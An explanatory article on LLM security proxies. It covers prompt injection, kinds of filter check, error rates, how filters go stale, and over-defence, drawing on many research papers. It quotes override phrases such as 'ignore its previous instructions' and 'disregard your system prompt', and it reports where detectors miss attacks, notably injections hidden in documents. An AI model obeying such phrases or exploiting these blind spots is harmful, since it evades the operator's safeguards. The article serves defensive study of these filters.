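# Common failures of LLM security proxies in production: static rules, weak logging, added latency and isolated alerts

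## What an LLM security proxy is and what it does to a request

An LLM security proxy is a service that sits between an application and a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text in response to text. It inspects the application's prompts and the model's responses and enforces a policy on both. The policy is the set of rules, classifier versions, thresholds and actions in force at a given time. Vendors also call the proxy an AI firewall or a guardrail service. Companies install one mainly to keep sensitive data and harmful content from passing in either direction, and to catch text that outsiders use to try to take control of the model.

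Several vendors sell or publish LLM security proxies. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes a proxy between applications and model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic that flags or blocks harmful prompts and responses. Google Cloud offers Model Armor, which also covers applications hosted with other cloud providers, according to its *Model Armor overview*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which evaluates the input and, if the input passes, the model's response, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. Microsoft builds guardrails into Foundry, its platform for AI models and agents. Cisco documents a guardrail proxy that runs on the operator's own machine. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, accepts checks from many suppliers, listed in its *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails*.

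### What lies inside the proxy and what lies outside

*Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines an AI firewall by its components. The firewall includes prompt analysis, output inspection, the engine that decides whether the policy allows them, and the resulting action. It excludes the model, the conventional web firewall and user authentication. These definitions are useful because they are precise, but vendors don't have to follow them. The document is an Internet-Draft, one independent researcher's work in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard and expires on 10 February 2027.

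A web application firewall protects websites against technical attacks, such as database commands typed into a form field, by comparing web requests with known attack patterns. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, argue that this fails on conversation because a manipulative message can be well-formed web traffic with no malicious code. They work for NeuralTrust, a vendor in this market, and some of their contrasts fit an ideal product better than the ones on sale. For example, they write that a web application firewall judges each request alone, whereas a firewall for language models must follow the whole conversation. But Google Cloud lists among the limitations of its Model Armor that it also inspects each prompt and response independently and keeps no conversation history. The sounder distinction is that a proxy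 checks the language of prompts and responses, even if only with simple patterns.

An AI gateway gives many applications one entrance to many models. It authenticates the caller, chooses the model and limits usage. Gaikwad's draft does not include content inspection among a gateway's functions, but real services combine the gateway and security proxy roles. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models. It handles credentials, routing and spending limits for its traffic in general, but it searches prompts for personal and payment data only in use cases whose data classification requires that. It is therefore an LLM security proxy only for those use cases.

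Developers also train models to decline some requests. Such a refusal is an ordinary response that takes a full model call, and it can change when the developer releases a new version. A proxy's block comes from outside the model. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao shows a prompt that Cloudflare's service stopped before it reached an OpenAI model, and the user received a fixed message. The two events look alike to the customer, so Gaikwad uses a separate false refusal rate for legitimate requests refused anywhere in the system, whether by the firewall, the model, a business rule or a usage limit.

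Permission controls limit which tools a model can use. A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, such as an order lookup or a refund. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested a control that hides a tool from any AI agent whose attributes do not permit its use and checks authorisation again when the tool is called. This limit applies whichever model is connected, even if some text has badly misled it. It does not stop a card number from being sent in a permitted call, so content inspection has to catch that. PayPal keeps tool governance on a separate platform from content inspection.

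### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant. A customer writes that order 4417 has not arrived, asks for a refund, and includes a full card number. The table shows what happens to the message as it passes through a proxy in the usual position, between the shop's application and the model.

| Step | What happens | Does it cross the proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The message reaches the shop's application, which checks the login | No |
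| Retrieval | The application searches the help centre and finds the refund rules | No |
| Inbound inspection | The application sends its own instructions, the refund rules and the message as one prompt; the proxy masks the card number | Yes |
| Model call | The model processes the masked prompt | No, only its input and output do |
| Proposed tool call | The model's response asks for a lookup of order 4417 | Yes |
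| Tool run | The application queries the order database | No |
| Tool result | The application sends the order record to the model in a second prompt | Yes |
| Outbound inspection | The model writes its answer; the proxy checks it for other people's data and forbidden content | Yes |
| Delivery | The application shows the answer and may start the refund | No |

An ordinary proxy therefore handles only the text that describes a search, database query or refund, and never observes the action itself. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes the same limit in AWS's own product. A guardrail at the model boundary inspects neither what an agent passes to a tool at the moment of execution nor the data that one agent hands to another. AWS's remedy is to add checks inside the agent's code, before and after each tool runs.

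Text can also cross the proxy without inspection, which is easier to overlook. Even if all model traffic passes through the proxy, the order record may not have been checked. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how a developer can check only the customer's own words and skip retrieved search results, on the grounds that they come from trusted sources. In agentgateway, another gateway product, request checks cover tool results by default, but they cover the arguments of tool calls only if the operator adds them. Cisco's proxy inspects tool results only for tools the operator has listed as sensitive. In Microsoft's Foundry, checks on tool calls and tool responses are a preview feature, available for agents but not for plain model deployments.

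### Prompt injection

The order record matters because of prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved material as text, and it can't always distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest.

Injection is direct when the attacker writes to the assistant, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result that the application fetches. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) distinguishes the two by who controls the channel, and cites Greshake and colleagues (2023) for the indirect kind. In the shop's case, a direct injection would be in the chat message. An indirect one might be in a supplier's product page or a free-text field of the order record, and the customer who triggers it may be innocent. Microsoft calls the two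 kinds user prompt attacks and document attacks, and scans for document attacks in both user input and tool responses.

A proxy needs to check traffic in both directions because, as Gaikwad notes, inbound inspection alone cannot prevent a model from leaking personal information, and outbound inspection alone lets malicious content reach the model.

### Three kinds of check

A signature rule is a fixed pattern, such as a word list or a regular expression (a formula that describes a pattern of characters). A rule for sixteen consecutive digits finds the card number in the customer's message. It also matches a sixteen-digit parcel number, because the pattern doesn't include what the digits are for. The rule always gives the same result on the same text, which makes its decisions easy to explain.

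A classifier is a trained model that scores text as benign or malicious. "This delay is killing me" would trigger a word list for violence, but a classifier trained on many similar complaints should give it a low score. The operator chooses the score at which the proxy reacts. Model Armor has three settings, which range from reacting only to high-confidence violations to reacting to any slight indication of one. Google Cloud warns that the most sensitive setting catches more but also raises more false alarms, and advises against it for general content categories such as harassment.

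An LLM judge is a general language model that answers a written question about the text. The shop could ask one whether a draft answer promises a delivery date, and the judge should pass "your parcel has left the warehouse" and flag "it will certainly be there on Friday". *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) uses a judge for a finer distinction in an assistant for security analysts. The judge has to pass log lines that describe a failed login and block log lines that contain instructions to the model. The two kinds share much of their vocabulary, so a word list would separate them poorly.

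A classifier can be hard to tell from a judge because both can be built on language models. Cloudflare's launch version, for example, ran on Llama Guard 3 8B, a moderation tool that Meta built on a language model. It counts as a classifier because Meta trained it for that one task, while a judge takes its task from the prompt.

Products commonly combine these methods. In Cisco's documented default strategy for prompts, local rules run first, and a serious match blocks the prompt immediately. Ambiguous matches go to an LLM judge, and by default, text with no matches does too. In Cisco's sequence for a single prompt, the proxy then merges the findings, applies any exceptions, computes the final action and writes the result to an audit store. The proxy checks responses with the rules alone unless the operator changes the setting.

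### Allow, redact, block or record

The policy assigns an action to each finding. The proxy can allow the text, redact part of it, block it, or only record the finding and let the text through. A policy that only records findings on live traffic is running in shadow mode.

Redaction can keep a model from completing a task, though less obviously than blocking does. Sasidharan and colleagues note that a model cannot apply an age-based rule to a date of birth that the gateway has masked. PayPal's gateway can instead replace each sensitive value it detects with a realistic substitute in the same format, then restore the original in the response. The provider never receives the detected originals, and the model still has usable values. Detection is probabilistic, however, so any value the gateway misses reaches the provider unchanged.

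Which of these actions a proxy takes depends on its configuration and on how the application connects to it. Cisco ships its guardrail switched off, and when an operator enables it, the default mode records findings without enforcing them. Google Cloud distinguishes "inspect only" from "inspect and block" and recommends starting with "inspect only". When an application calls Google Cloud's Model Armor directly through its API, the service only returns a verdict, and the application has to do any blocking itself.

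### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Two rates describe the accuracy of a check. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Suppose that a check processes 10,000 messages to the shop, of which 100 are malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
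| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 90/100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 99/9,900, or 1%. Even so, more than half of the flagged messages (99 of 189) come from ordinary customers, because benign messages are much more common. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were malicious, the same rates would produce about 9 correct flags and 100 wrong ones.

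Gaikwad defines both rates by what a firewall blocks. If we count flags instead, the rates also apply to a check in shadow mode, which stops nothing. A benign item that the proxy stops is a false block, and false blocks are the only wrongly flagged items a customer notices.

A check's false positive and detection rates both depend on the test items. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, added a new detector to an open-source tool. The detector caused no new false positives on 56 ordinary items, but it caused ten more on 339 harmless items chosen for their attack-related vocabulary, raising the rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. Detection varied even more by type of attack, with the tool's pattern rules catching about 92% of openly worded attempts to override instructions and 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. A vendor's single accuracy figure therefore means little without a description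 of the test set, and a shop would need rates measured on its own customers' messages.

### The four failures

A proxy that works well when installed can still fail in production in four ways. Its rules go stale when attacks, traffic or the protected application change but the policy does not, and it becomes less accurate. Its logging is too weak when investigators cannot tell from the stored data what happened in an interaction. Its latency is excessive when the checks delay the answer, or parts of a streamed answer, too long for a usable conversation. Its alerts are isolated when nobody connects them to the organisation's other security records about the same user, session or event.

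## Why filter rules lose accuracy when nobody changes them

A proxy's policy can go stale even if its rules, classifiers and thresholds haven't changed since installation. A filter that misses 30% of attacks today is stale only if it used to miss a smaller share.

### Staleness, poor generalisation and misconfiguration

Two other faults can cause the same misses. Some filters were weak against unfamiliar attacks from the start, but the operator tested them only on familiar ones. Others are misconfigured. The online shop's proxy might skip order records because nobody turned on inspection of tool results, or miss all but the most blatant attacks because its threshold is too high.

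An operator that kept the test set from installation can work out whether a filter was changed, is out of date or never generalised. An unchanged classifier gives the same text the same score, so a worse result on the old test set means that someone changed a setting or a version. If the old result holds but the proxy does badly on this month's attacks, the operator can test it on attacks that existed at installation but were not in the classifier's training data. Poor results on those attacks suggest that the filter never generalised, while good results suggest that it is out of date. The operator also needs to know which version ran when, because a vendor that hosts the filter may replace the classifier without telling the operator.

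### Static and rule-based are different properties

The phrase "static rules" suggests that only rules age. In fact some rules barely age at all, and an unchanged classifier does.

Payment card numbers follow a checksum called the Luhn formula, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten, and for the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 it is 30. Only about one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes, so adding the checksum to the shop's pattern would prevent most false alarms from parcel numbers. Customers can't pay with a number that breaks the formula, so this rule goes out of date only if the card industry changes its numbering.

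How fast a filter loses accuracy depends mostly on whether the people who send the text can change the feature that triggers it. Attackers can avoid a list of phrases copied from last year's attacks by choosing other words, so the list loses accuracy faster than a static rule that checks a feature they can't change. A classifier that nobody retrains has a similar problem because its training examples stop at a certain date.

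### Why detection should fall over time

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers fit checks to the attacks they know.
2. Attackers see which messages a filter refuses, and they adapt.
3. The policy changes only when someone changes it.
4. Therefore, the policy catches a falling share of attacks.

Developers fit checks to known attacks because they have no others to work from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites work in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences, which is good evidence that attackers who adapt to a fixed defence can defeat it. Many attackers copy published attacks instead of adapting to a particular defence, but the published attacks change too.

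Policies change slowly because changing them takes people's time. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a filter for language models, needed 40 to 90 hours to add protection against one new threat by hand. They could handle three or four threats a month, but 15 arrived in about two months of 2026.

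Older kinds of security rule show a similar pattern. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) examined Sigma, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. The median gap between changes that widened a rule's coverage was 125 days, compared with 32 days between fixes for false alarms, probably because false alarms produce complaints and missed attacks usually don't. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a nine-year history of Sigma and a similar collection from Splunk, in which maintainers had not revised the detection logic of 44% of rules. These rules search logs, not prompts, so the figures are evidence only about maintenance habits.

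An unchanged filter's overall detection rate is (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*, where *s* is the share of attacks that are new, *a* is the detection rate on old attacks and *b* is the detection rate on new ones. If a filter catches 95% of old attacks and 40% of new ones, it catches about 92% overall when 5% of attacks are new, and about 68% when half are new. The overall rate therefore falls only if new attacks become more common and the filter is worse at catching them. Skeptics can object that attackers mostly reuse old attacks, which keeps *s* small, or that learned classifiers generalise, which keeps *b* close to *a*.

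### Do attackers mostly reuse old attacks?

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed detector on jailbreaks in chronological order. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. The benign queries came from real conversations with a chatbot.

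About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten for each day. They weighted about half the draws by total votes, to imitate novices who pick a well-known jailbreak, and half by how fast votes were rising, to imitate people who follow the latest ones. They added 900 more from a collection of forum posts and similar sources, after checking the labels by hand.

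A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The researchers compared this detector with two that they retrained every week. One used correct human labels for every message. The other classified the week's messages itself, and the researchers added them to its training data without correcting its labels. The table gives detection rates over the whole test period.

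| Detector | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's versions resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. It worked less well when the researchers started with only one week of human labels. At a 1% false-positive rate, that self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly less than the 98.0% caught by a detector that nobody retrained. Sudden change was a bigger problem. When the researchers tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from their dataset, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other among the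 prompts that produced harmful answers.

These results partly support the reuse objection, since an unchanged detector lost only a few percentage points in nine months. However, the researchers partly built reuse into the test. The 3,000 prompts from the voting site came from just 76 distinct jailbreaks, and the novice half of the draws favoured the popular ones. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. A detector could lose accuracy much faster on a service that people target deliberately. The data are also dated, because both models and attacks have changed a great deal since 2023.

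### Newer tests in order of date

The most useful recent test comes from Sangfor, which put a filter into production on 30 March 2026. Ming and colleagues tested that version on six threats that surfaced between April and June. Three were jailbreak techniques, and three were categories of harmful content that the filter's training had not covered. They scored it by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 100. The filter's F1 averaged 58 on the six threats, ranging from 22 to 84, compared with an average of 85 on six general safety benchmarks.

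The filter missed harmful messages and flagged benign ones. It caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling. On one jailbreak technique, it caught 97% of the harmful messages but also flagged 67% of benign messages written in the same style. Its F1 on that technique was still 84, the best of the six.

The researchers chose the six threats from those that had got past the filter, so the average of 58 doesn't measure its accuracy on all of that spring's traffic. Ageing also explains only part of the gap. Requests for help with gambling existed before March, and the filter would presumably have handled them just as badly on its first day. Its accuracy in practice fell when customers began to send more of them, so staleness and poor generalisation overlap here. The test does show why operators can't rely on a fixed benchmark to detect staleness, since an unchanged filter gets the same score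 on it every month, however the traffic changes.

Malware research has cleaner evidence that detectors lose accuracy as they age. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector that researchers trained on three months of data and then tested on each later month. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The unchanged detector caught 97% to 99% of the known families but 70% to 96% of the new ones. In the last two months it caught 96.2% overall, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%. This fits the formula above, which predicts that reuse slows the decline but does not stop it.

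In another neighbouring field, *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of domain names generated by malware, using data up to 2025. All three missed sharply more as the gap between the training year and the test year widened. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on older comments from a public discussion dataset and tested it on later ones. The classifier caught 84.5% of toxic comments without an update and 87.8% with one. Some of this modest difference may come from the extra training rather than the dates of the comments.

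### Do learned classifiers generalise?

Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, measured how well classifiers handle text from unfamiliar sources. The test used 18 datasets with 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were simple models that used a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

Fomin's main measure was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

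Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the data, divides it into parts, trains the classifier on all but one part and tests it on the remainder. The test items are new to the classifier, but they come from the same datasets as the training items. The AUC on this test was 0.996. Fomin then left one whole dataset out of training, tested on it, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. In this leave-one-dataset-out test, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the classifier put a malicious and a benign item in the wrong order about 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% before. Across four language models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

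The main reason seems to be that the classifiers learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious text and five only benign text, so a classifier could do well by detecting, for example, that a sample was formatted like a company email. A separate classifier identified a sample's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

This tests generalisation, not ageing. Fomin did not order the datasets by date, so a dataset left out of training could be older than the training data. The classifier had this weakness as soon as training ended, and the same test a year later would give the same result. The weakness still matters for ageing, because a classifier that does badly on unfamiliar text can lose more accuracy when the traffic changes.

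Filters differ widely in how much accuracy they lose on unfamiliar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on novel ones. For IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some filters had the public benchmarks in their training data. A filter's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how well it may generalise to new prompts.

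### How confident detectors are when they miss

If a classifier becomes less certain as attacks move away from its training data, people can review the uncertain cases. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three public detectors, one from Protect AI and two from Meta. For each, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of benign direct prompts and kept it for other kinds of text.

The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack, but their confidence that the missed text was not an attack barely varied. Biswas averaged the probability the detectors gave for this over the missed attacks, and got between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. An LLM judge tested in the same way was just as confident when it missed attacks.

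This is partly arithmetic, because a missed attack must score below the threshold. The three detectors' thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, so the measure could not have fallen below about 0.97. Biswas therefore checked the scores themselves and found that missed attacks averaged roughly 0.001 to 0.007, between two and thirty times lower than the threshold. A team that reviewed only scores just below the threshold would find few of them.

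Biswas compared different kinds of attack, not attacks from different dates. The detectors also missed 53% to 84% of the direct injections in the dataset used to set their thresholds, so they were weak before anything changed. The finding matters for stale filters because it rules out a warning sign that operators might otherwise rely on.

### Changes other than new attacks

A filter can also lose accuracy when attacks arrive through a new channel. Suppose the shop chose its proxy to check customers' messages, then later let the assistant read suppliers' documents. In Biswas's tests, the three detectors missed 14%, 1% and 8% of jailbreaks in standalone prompts, but 69%, 69% and 97% of instructions that appeared inside a document and changed the model's task. The Protect AI detector also flagged 40% of benign documents, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of benign prompts.

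Setting a new threshold for documents would not have fixed these three detectors, because their scores for malicious and benign documents overlapped. At a false-positive rate of 1% on documents, they missed 96% to 100% of these instructions, and they would need different training. The LLM judge missed 80.5% at its old threshold, but a new threshold could help because it usually ranked malicious documents above benign ones (AUC 0.909).

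The company may also replace the model behind the filter. If the filter is a separate classifier that checks only text, it will still give the same text the same score. But the new model may write different answers and be vulnerable to different attacks, so old measurements of the whole system no longer apply.

The danger is more direct if the filter uses the protected model's internal data. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. They added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifiers gave 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8.

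The experiment probably exaggerates the risk from small updates. Sahoo and colleagues say that noise of size 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree. But their formula adds random noise separately to each of the embedding's 896 or more numbers. The combined noise is about 0.6 times as long as the embedding, which would turn it by about 30 degrees. They also did not test real updates, which they acknowledge may behave differently. Their advice to retrain such a classifier whenever the model changes is still sensible, since two versions of a model may represent text differently.

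Filters also lose accuracy when ordinary users start to ask about different things. If a clothes shop starts to sell medicines, customers will ask about doses and overdoses, and a filter that used to work well may block those questions. To allow 5% false positives, operators set the threshold at the score that 95% of a sample of benign prompts do not exceed. If later benign prompts tend to score higher, more than 5% of them will exceed the threshold.

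Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond AUROC* by setting thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of benign prompts, then applying them to prompts from real users. For one detector, the actual rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. The study compared two kinds of traffic rather than two dates, but a shop whose customers change would face the same problem.

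Such a change may not show up in the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. In the malware test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the unchanged detector's AUC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold that should have produced 0.1% false positives produced 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At 0.62%, a million benign files would trigger 6,200 false alarms instead of the expected 1,000.

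### When the block rate falls

If the shop's proxy blocks fewer messages this month, attackers may have lost interest, or the filter may be missing more attacks. The block rate alone can't show which, because it depends on the number of attacks, the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

The table uses the earlier example, where the proxy flagged 189 of 10,000 messages. We assume that the proxy blocks every message it flags and that the false-positive rate stays at 1%.

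| Situation | Malicious messages | Detection rate | Total blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 100 | 90% | 189 | 10 |
| Fewer attacks | 50 | 90% | about 145 | 5 |
| Same number, more misses | 100 | 45% | 144 | 55 |
| More attacks, many more misses | 200 | 22.5% | 143 | 155 |

The last three situations look almost identical on a chart of blocked messages, but the number of missed attacks ranges from 5 to 155. A steady block rate doesn't mean the filter is still accurate. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that harmful messages a classifier misses count as allowed traffic and leave the number of blocks unchanged.

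The proxy won't report an error in any of these cases. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until correct labels arrive. In production that may take days or weeks.

Automatic monitors can give a warning, but they miss some changes. Some compare the wording of new and old traffic. Xin and colleagues found that an overall comparison of this kind missed changes in harmful content that more specific monitors caught. Ming and colleagues tested a system that updates itself when prompts look unusual. It never reacted to two of their new harmful categories because those messages looked ordinary.

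Sandoval and Topcu use the classifier's internal data to estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong, tracking allowed and blocked items separately. In a simulation, they gradually added a new category of harmful content to recorded traffic, and their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. In 90 runs with no change, it raised 14 false alarms. At the median alarm, 11.5% of incoming items came from the new category. Where about 1% of messages are malicious, a new attack could do a lot of damage without ever becoming that common. The method also requires access to the classifier's internals, which an operator who rents a hosted filter may not have.

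The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of allowed messages. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 2 missed attacks on average in the table's "fewer attacks" case, and about 17 in the "same number, more misses" case. Labeling 3,000 messages is a lot of work for a small shop, but a sample of 100 would probably contain no missed attacks in either case. The shop can reduce the work by using a second, different detector to pick out suspicious messages for review, but it still needs some random sampling to find attacks that both detectors miss.

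## Updating rules without blocking legitimate users

When a review of allowed messages turns up missed attacks, a rule added to stop them can also block legitimate messages. Suppose an attacker told the shop's assistant to ignore its previous instructions, and the team responded by blocking any message that contains both "ignore" and "previous". The proxy would then also block a customer who writes "Please ignore my previous message, the parcel has arrived". The team could confirm in a minute that the rule stops the attack, but they would have to test it on ordinary messages to find out which customers it blocks.

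### How small error rates add up

Suppose a proxy runs five checks, each of which wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, and blocks any request that at least one check flags. If the checks err independently, a benign request passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so the proxy blocks about 4.9% of benign requests. With twenty such checks, it would block about 18%.

Real checks are rarely independent. The total would range from 1%, if all five flagged the same benign requests, to 5%, if no two ever flagged the same one. Checks that react to the same words overlap a lot, so each extra check adds few false blocks but also catches few extra attacks. A team that wants a combined rate of 1% from five independent checks has to keep each one to about 0.2%.

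At a false-block rate of 4.9% per message, a customer who sends ten messages would have about a 40% chance of at least one false block if the errors were spread evenly over customers. In practice, they fall mostly on people who write about certain subjects.

### Over-defence

*InjecGuard* (2024) defines over-defence as a detector's tendency to label benign sentences malicious when they contain words common in prompt injections. In one of its examples, a Protect AI detector flagged a harmless sentence because it put too much weight on the word "ignore".

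A security trainer might ask an assistant why "disregard your system prompt" is a dangerous phrase. (A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model.) Blocking the question would be over-defence, because the trainer is mentioning an attack, not attempting one. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that a simple word-based classifier gave a very similar question a 0.717 probability of being an attack, well above its threshold of about 0.5. The classifier gave 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

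Some unwelcome blocks are not over-defence. When a card-number rule stops a parcel number, the block is false, but it isn't over-defence because the number contains no attack vocabulary. If the shop's assistant refuses the trainer's request because it only deals with orders, it may be applying its policy correctly. The case is harder to judge when a trainer pastes in a complete, working injection and asks for an explanation. The model might follow the pasted text, so a block is defensible even though the trainer is innocent.

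*InjecGuard* also introduced NotInject, a set of benign prompts that each contain one, two or three trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several recent filters on it. The Granite filter's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, though these rates represent only 2 and 12 prompts. The paper's own filter flagged none of the benign prompts.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested a defence that writes new rules as it encounters new attacks. Before it had any rules, it refused safe prompts no more often than the unprotected model did. After writing rules for four families of attack, it refused 9.6% of a set of safe prompts, including some with phrases such as "kill a process". The paper attributes these refusals to the classifier that decides when the rules apply, not to the number of rules.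 If so, improving the classifier would help more than deleting old rules.

### What PIDS-Bench measured

Shire and Kim tested seven detectors and a set of keyword rules on about 12,000 items. They trained three of the detectors themselves: two small language models (DeBERTa and DistilBERT) and a word-based classifier. Besides an ordinary test set, they used 1,472 benign prompts about security or AI instructions. They took 872 of these from public collections of conversations and instructions and wrote the other 600 to be difficult.

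| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Security-related, public | Security-related, written for the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 98.8 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 98.3 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-based | 96.6 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

Changing the threshold did not fix these false positives. DeBERTa gave about a third of the benign security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so they looked like clear attacks rather than borderline cases. At thresholds that kept F1 at 95 or above, the lowest share of public security-related prompts that any of the three detectors flagged was about 23%. The keyword rules were arguably worse, because they caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the benign security-related prompts.

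These figures come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't predict how often a shop would block legitimate customers, which depends on what those customers write about. If 1% of benign messages concerned security, a shop with DeBERTa's error rates would wrongly block about 1.5% of all benign messages. At a security training company where half did, the rate would be about 16%.

Error rates also varied by subject, which an overall average would hide. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary but only 43.5% of those about computer code. The word-based classifier caught 96.8% of the legal attacks but also flagged 25.2% of benign legal text, which came from European Court of Human Rights cases. A software company using DistilBERT would need to catch more attacks, while a law firm using the word-based classifier would need to block fewer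 legitimate clients.

### Retraining and resetting thresholds

Training a detector on more harmless text that looks like an attack can reduce false alarms, but the improvement may not extend to prompts unlike the added examples. When Shire and Kim added 419 benign security-related prompts to DeBERTa's training data, the share of prompts it flagged fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on those written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on public ones. The added examples resembled the researchers' own test prompts more than the public ones. A team that writes both its training examples and its test could easily overestimate the improvement.

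Shire and Kim did not try training examples that matched the public prompts, but *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) offers some evidence that closer matching works. It tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Training on matched benign examples cut the median false-positive rate from 80% to 17% on clean counterparts of attacks, and from 98% to 11% on benign look-alikes. Those results are for applications in the training data. In new applications, with a threshold set for them, the retrained probe stopped 74% of successful attacks, compared with 87% for a standard probe.

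Resetting the threshold helps when a model update causes a guardrail probe to block legitimate requests, a problem that separate text classifiers don't have. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts and then updated the underlying model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, reaching 15.1% in the worst case, while the AUC hardly changed. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without new labels.

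### Uber's update cycle

Uber's paper *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the company changes the policies of an LLM judge that checks what users send to its AI agents and what the agents answer. For each agent, the judge reads four written lists describing allowed requests, blocked requests, allowed responses and blocked responses. Uber normally updates a policy by changing these lists, not the judge.

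The proxy enforces a fixed copy of the lists, called a snapshot, so editing a draft doesn't change the live policy. To make a change, the team edits a separate copy. It draws ideas for changes from a discovery pool of past errors and tests them on examples held out from the drafting. Near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign stay together, either in the discovery pool or in the test set. Otherwise the team might write a rule for one version of an attack and then "confirm" it on another version.

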